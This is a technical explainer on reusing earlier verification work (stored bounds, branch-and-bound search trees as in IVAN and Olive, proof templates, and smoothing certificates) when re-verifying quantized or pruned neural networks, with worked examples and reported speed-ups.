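Looking up stored ranges takes time too, and the effort is wasted if few new checks land inside them. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the balance. If a network has L layers of similar cost, the ranges are stored at layer k, and a share ρ of the checks land inside them, reuse saves a fraction

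ρ × (L − k) / L

of the original time, minus the cost of preparing the ranges and comparing against them.

With seven layers and ranges stored at layer 3, a match rate of 50% saves 29% of the verification time. A match rate of 5% saves only 3%, so if preparation and comparison take 5%, verification is slower than it would be without stored ranges. Storing the ranges earlier in the network saves more time per match. Storing more ranges raises the match rate but makes every comparison slower.

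The advice to store wide ranges also has a limit, which follows from the formula. A neuron is *unstable* if its range includes both positive and negative values, so the verifier has to allow for it being either on or off. If the stored ranges cover many checks, any neuron that is unstable in one of those checks is also unstable in the stored ranges. Das and colleagues show that if the checks differ too much in which neurons are unstable, ranges wide enough to cover them all are usually too loose to prove anything.

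They tested this on large batches of checks around the same image, with the network unchanged. Their tool samples a few checks first, then decides whether to store ranges and, if so, where. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method that made no such choice. A team can take the same precaution after an update by trying the stored ranges on perhaps 20 of its 2,000 reference images. If only one or two pass, verifying the rest from scratch is probably quicker.

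## Re-verification with stored search trees, templates and samples

The stored ranges from the previous section work best when an update changes neuron values only slightly or in only a few layers. Quantization and pruning usually change weights in every layer, so many ranges can fail at once. Other parts of an earlier verification may still be reusable: the verifier's search tree, regions at an inner layer already proved safe, and the random noise used to compute a smoothing certificate.

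### Branch and bound on a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and three neurons:

n₁ = max(0, x)
n₂ = max(0, −x)
n₃ = max(0, y)

The network's score is 1.5 − n₁ − n₂ − 0.2n₃, and it outputs "class one" whenever the score is positive. The lowest possible score is 0.3, so the output is always "class one". But interval arithmetic assumes all three neurons can reach 1 at once, and its lower bound of −0.7 is too loose to prove this.

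Branch and bound therefore splits the problem by whether a neuron is on or off. If n₁ is on, x isn't negative, so n₂ must be zero. If n₁ is off, n₁ is zero. Either way, the bound improves. Suppose the verifier splits on n₃ first and n₁ second.

| Case | Lower bound on the score | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | −0.7 | split on n₃ |
| n₃ on | −0.7 | split on n₁ |
| n₃ off | −0.5 | split on n₁ |
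| n₃ on, n₁ on | 0.3 | proved |
| n₃ on, n₁ off | 0.3 | proved |
| n₃ off, n₁ on | 0.5 | proved |
| n₃ off, n₁ off | 0.5 | proved |

The proof takes seven checks. The cases form a *search tree*, and the four cases at the bottom are its *leaves*.

Now suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest quarter, which changes the score to 1.5 − n₁ − n₂ − 0.25n₃. A verifier that starts from scratch needs seven checks, and the first three fail as before. With the stored tree, it can check only the four leaves, where the bounds are now 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. Every neuron is either on or off whatever the weights are, so the leaves still cover every input.

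The split on n₃ achieved very little. Without it, the tree has only two leaves, "n₁ on" and "n₁ off", and the bound is 0.25 in both. Two checks are then enough to verify the quantized network.

### Pruning the tree with IVAN

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) automates these steps in a tool called IVAN. IVAN scores each split by how much the lower bound rose in the worse of the two resulting cases. In the example, the split on n₃ scores 0 and each split on n₁ scores 1. IVAN deletes the low-scoring splits and starts verifying the new network from the leaves that remain. If a leaf no longer gives a proof, IVAN splits it further, favouring neurons whose splits worked well last time.

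The verifier checks every leaf again on the new weights, so the result is as strong as a verification from scratch. Starting from the old leaves can save only about half the checks, as with the stored input ranges in the previous section, but deleting splits can save much more.

The table gives IVAN's speed-up over the same verifier without reuse, for local robustness checks on quantized networks.

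| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Photographs, wider network | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Photographs, deeper network | 3.21 | 1.25 |

Ugare and colleagues report an average speed-up of 2.4x on these image classifiers and 3.8x on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The gain is larger at 16 bits because the weights change less, so the stored search tree fits the new network better.

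Most of the saving comes from difficult checks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speed-up, because pruning cut a tree of 345 cases to one with 14 leaves. On the same network, 83 easy checks were barely faster, but together they took only about 16 seconds.

Reusing the whole tree without pruning can slow verification down, as it did on the wider photograph network with 8-bit weights, where the speed fell to 0.75 times the original. Starting from scratch with the improved order of splits was faster than plain reuse in nine of the ten cases in the table. Ugare and colleagues also tried the warm-start feature of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and found that it hardly helped.

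IVAN also loses its advantage when the weights change a lot. The researchers altered every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. At 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as the ordinary verifier. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, because reusing the old tree led to poor splits.

If only the last layer changes, an owner can calculate in advance how much change the old tree allows. For a single score, Ugare and colleagues prove that the tree still works if the Euclidean size of the weight change is at most the lowest leaf bound divided by the largest possible length of the last hidden layer's output. In the example, the lowest leaf bound is 0.3 and the largest length is √2, so the limit is about 0.21. Rounding 0.2 to 0.25 is a change of 0.05, so the quantized network needs no new checks.

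On the 8-bit convolutional digit network, IVAN also settled four checks on which the ordinary verifier had timed out. Inputs like these can make the compressed network look more robust than the baseline, as can happen with any change of verifier or time limit, so the team should list them separately.

### Looking for lost robustness first

IVAN treats all the remaining leaves alike, although one real counterexample is enough to end the search. Olive, the tool presented in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), therefore starts with the leaves that seem most likely to contain a real counterexample. It ranks leaves by how many splits lie above them and how low their old bounds were. A counterexample from a leaf with many splits above it is more likely to be real, because fewer neurons are left to approximate.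 A low bound means that the old network came closer to violating the property there.

A greedy version of Olive always picks the leaf with the most splits and uses the bound to break ties. This works badly if the update has moved the weak spot elsewhere. A balanced version also checks some less suspicious leaves, using a multi-armed bandit method. In one small example, the greedy version needed six checks to find a counterexample and the balanced version needed four.

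The researchers compared the tools on 1,445 robustness problems, using 15 pruned or quantized versions of five image classifiers. Olive had a higher average speed-up than IVAN on 14 of the 15 versions. On one pruned digit network, the speed-up over plain branch and bound was about 35 times for Olive and 2.3 times for IVAN. Almost all of Olive's advantage came from inputs with a counterexample. On inputs where the network was still robust, the two tools took about the same time because both had to check every leaf.

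However, IVAN did better on the problems that plain branch and bound could not finish within 1,000 seconds. The published counts add up to 105 of these problems solved by IVAN, 78 by the greedy version of Olive and 85 by the balanced version. Olive therefore suits a team that wants to know quickly whether an update has broken anything, while IVAN may be better for a team that wants as few timeouts as possible.

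Neither tool's figures will carry over directly to a baseline with a fixed ε. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate ε for each image so that the old tree would be reasonably large, usually 100 to 500 cases. A baseline with a fixed ε will contain many easier inputs, for which reusing the old tree saves little work.

The comparison with other verifiers also depends on hardware. The researchers used a cloud machine with 60 virtual processors and mention no graphics card. On that machine, α,β-CROWN starting from scratch was usually no faster than plain branch and bound. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics card. An owner who has one should time a fresh run of α,β-CROWN before switching to an incremental tool.

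For reference inputs that already had a counterexample before the update, *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) first searches the leaf that contained the old counterexample and moves to the other leaves only if that leaf no longer has any. Running the old counterexample through the new network takes even less computation, so it can be done first. If the answer still changes, the input is still not robust and the verifier doesn't need to run.

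### Proof templates

A *proof template* is a region at an inner layer where every point is known to lead to the right answer. To check a new set of perturbed inputs, the verifier calculates their possible values at that layer. If these all lie inside the template, the proof is finished and the verifier can skip the later layers.

For the two-step classifier, where p = a + b and q = a − b, the exact ranges from the previous section can serve as a template. They run from 0.4 to 1.4 for p and from 0 to 1 for q, and the score is positive everywhere within them. At the input (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, p runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and q from 0.1 to 0.5. Both ranges lie inside the template, which proves robustness. At (0.3, 0.25), q can fall to −0.15, which is outside the template. The classifier is robust there too, but the verifier has to finish its computation to prove it.

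This resembles a stored range from the previous section, but one template can serve many different perturbations of the same image. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2022). They made regions from noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel, then checked 2 by 2 patches in which the pixels could take any value. Such patches are far outside the noise limit at the input, but the values they could produce lay inside the noise region for 61% of patches at the first layer and 83% at the fifth.

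Fischer and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The verifier's bounds get looser from layer to layer, so one region is more likely to contain another. The network also gradually discards details of individual pixels, so the representations of similar images become more alike in later layers.

Templates are worth building only when many checks can reuse them. A 2 by 2 patch can go in 729 positions on a digit image, and each position needs its own check. Verifiers also divide a range of rotations and brightness changes into hundreds of smaller ranges and check each one. Local robustness at a single ε usually takes one check per image, so building a template for each image would take more work than it saved.

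After compression, the templates need a new proof because the later layers have changed. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic adapt templates to compressed networks in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (2022), which Das and colleagues summarise. In a seven-layer network with four templates at layer 2, proving the templates again takes 20 steps (four regions through five layers), while verifying all 729 patch positions from scratch takes about 5,100. Each patch must still pass through the first two layers of the compressed network, and any patch that falls outside the templates must also pass through the rest.

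The method handles patches, geometric changes and changes to a few pixels, and it works with incomplete verifiers.

### When templates slow verification down

The formula for proof reuse in the previous section gives the share of time saved. Expressed as a speed-up, it becomes

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ × (L − k) / L),

for templates at layer k of L, a match rate of ρ, and an overhead of c (the time spent building and comparing templates, as a share of ordinary verification time).

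With seven layers, templates at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.1, a match rate of 80% makes verification 1 / (1.1 − 0.57), or about 1.9, times as fast as without templates. At a match rate of 10%, the factor is 0.97, so verification is slightly slower. The break-even match rate is 14%.

Das and colleagues trace low match rates to unstable neurons, which the verifier leaves undecided between on and off. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each check leaves 10 undecided. If it is always the same 10, a template covering every check has only those 10 undecided. If each check leaves a random 10 undecided, a template covering 100 checks has almost all 200 undecided, which is usually too many for a proof.

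They measure this by counting the neurons that stay fixed across a given share of the checks. In the first layer, the count usually dropped quickly as that share rose, and few checks matched. Later layers usually did better. A high count does not guarantee matches, though. In some networks that process photographs, most early neurons were fixed in the same way across checks, but their value ranges differed too much to fit in one template.

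Networks trained to be provably robust generally had higher match rates than ordinary or adversarially trained ones. On one adversarially trained digit-recognition network, templates at the layers used in earlier work matched only 0.5% of checks, and verification slowed to 0.91 times its normal speed. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, chose other layers, where templates matched 89% of checks and verification ran at 1.17 times its normal speed.

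To make this choice, FastCert samples 200 checks per image and tries one, two or four templates at each layer. Across 48 test settings, its average speedup over the earlier template method was 1.13 times. Where templates could not help, the earlier method slowed verification by 10% on average and FastCert slowed it by 1.6%. These tests reused templates on an unchanged network with 75,000 checks per image, so they show when templates can work but don't measure the saving after compression.

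### Reusing the noise behind a smoothing certificate

A smoothing certificate depends on a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the top class on a noisy copy of the input. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) extends the certificate to a compressed network by measuring how often that network disagrees with the original.

Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that they give different answers on a noisy copy. The old network gives the top class with probability at least p, and the new network changes the answer with probability at most ζ. The new network therefore gives the top class with probability at least p − ζ. If this is greater than 0.5, the certified radius is

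R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

To estimate ζ, the program recreates the old noisy copies from stored random seeds, runs the new network on some of them and compares its outputs with the stored ones, so the old network doesn't have to run again. This was twice as fast as using fresh noise, and the stored data took up less than 2 MB in the largest test.

Suppose the original certificate used 100,000 copies and gave a p of 0.90. With σ at 0.25, the radius is 0.32. The quantized network runs on 1,000 of these copies, and its output differs from the original network's on five. The 99.9% upper bound on the rate of disagreement, ζ, is about 0.016, so p − ζ is 0.884 and the new radius is 0.30. A fresh certificate with 1,000 copies would give a radius of about 0.28 and would need more than 2,000 copies to reach 0.30.

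The saving arises because a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near a half. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, with a target error of 0.5% and 99% confidence, a true rate of 5% requires 41,500 samples and a rate of 50% requires 216,900.

Subtracting ζ shrinks the radius more when p is close to 1. With p at 0.999, a ζ of 0.01 would cut the radius from 0.77 to 0.57. The method therefore returns to ordinary smoothing when p is above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.99 or 0.995.

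The new certificate holds only if both estimates are correct. If each has a 0.1% chance of error, the combined confidence is at least 99.8%. The certificate, like any smoothing certificate, covers only the vote over noisy copies of the input.

In the best result, certifying an 8-bit network on 500 small photographs took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a speed-up of 4.1. On ImageNet, certification at the same average radius took 40.6 hours instead of 53.9. The speed-up depends heavily on the noise level. For the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, it averaged 1.29 with σ at 0.25 and 2.6 with σ at 1. The method saves the most time when the votes are close, and more noise makes them closer.

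Heavy pruning removes the benefit because the networks disagree more often. With 20% of its weights removed, the ImageNet network took longer to certify with the method than from scratch at two of the three noise levels, and almost the same time at the third. The method also helps only when the owner wants to use fewer copies than before. Above about 70% of the original number, ordinary smoothing gave larger radii.

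### Choosing a method for a compressed network

| | Search tree | Proof templates | Noise samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable changes | Quantization, light pruning, small fine-tuning | Quantization and other slight weight changes, if each image needs hundreds of checks | Quantization or light pruning of a smoothed network |
| What the owner must have stored | Every split, with the bound in each case | Each template, its layer and the class it proves | For each input, the top class, p, the random seeds and the answer on each copy |
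| What the result guarantees | A proof or counterexample for the new network, if the search finishes | A proof for each match, once the template is proved on the new network | A Euclidean radius for the new network's vote, at a stated confidence |
| When it is likely to fail or waste time | Large weight changes | Low match rates | Frequent disagreement or votes that are nearly unanimous |

An owner choosing between several compressed versions of a network benefits most, because they can reuse one stored verification for all of them. The published speed-ups don't include the time for that first verification. If nobody kept the tree or the seeds, the owner has to repeat the first verification, and for a single update it is then simpler to verify the new network directly.

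If the chip running a quantized network rounds the values passed between layers as well as the weights, a proof from a search tree or template covers that rounding only if the verifier models it. The smoothing method runs the quantized network itself, so the disagreement it measures includes the effects of rounding on the test machine. The owner should therefore run it on the same kind of chip as the one in service.

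### When the architecture changes

Incremental verifiers generally assume that the new network has the same layers and neurons as the old one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) includes both this condition and similar weights in its definition of incremental verification. If a team replaces a network with one of a different design, a stored split on "neuron 57" no longer refers to anything useful, and a template for 200 neurons cannot be compared with a layer of 150.

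Pruning a single weight sets it to zero and leaves every neuron in place, so the architecture stays the same. If the team deletes whole neurons to make the network faster, it can still give the verifier a version in the old layout, with zeros in place of the missing weights. The old search tree then applies, provided that the two versions compute the same function.

Trees that split the inputs instead of the neurons are also easier to keep, because a division of x into "below 0" and "0 or above" covers every input for any network with the same inputs. IVAN used this kind of tree for the collision-avoidance networks. The old division remains valid for a new network design, but there is little reason to expect it to be efficient.

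The smoothing method is the least restrictive because its proof uses only the two networks' answers. The new network can have a completely different structure if it takes the same inputs and uses the same classes. But two independently designed networks may disagree often. If ζ is 0.1, a p of 0.90 falls to 0.80 and the radius in the example falls from 0.32 to 0.21. Certifying the new network from scratch may well give a larger radius, so the team should measure disagreement on a few inputs before deciding whether to reuse the old certificate.
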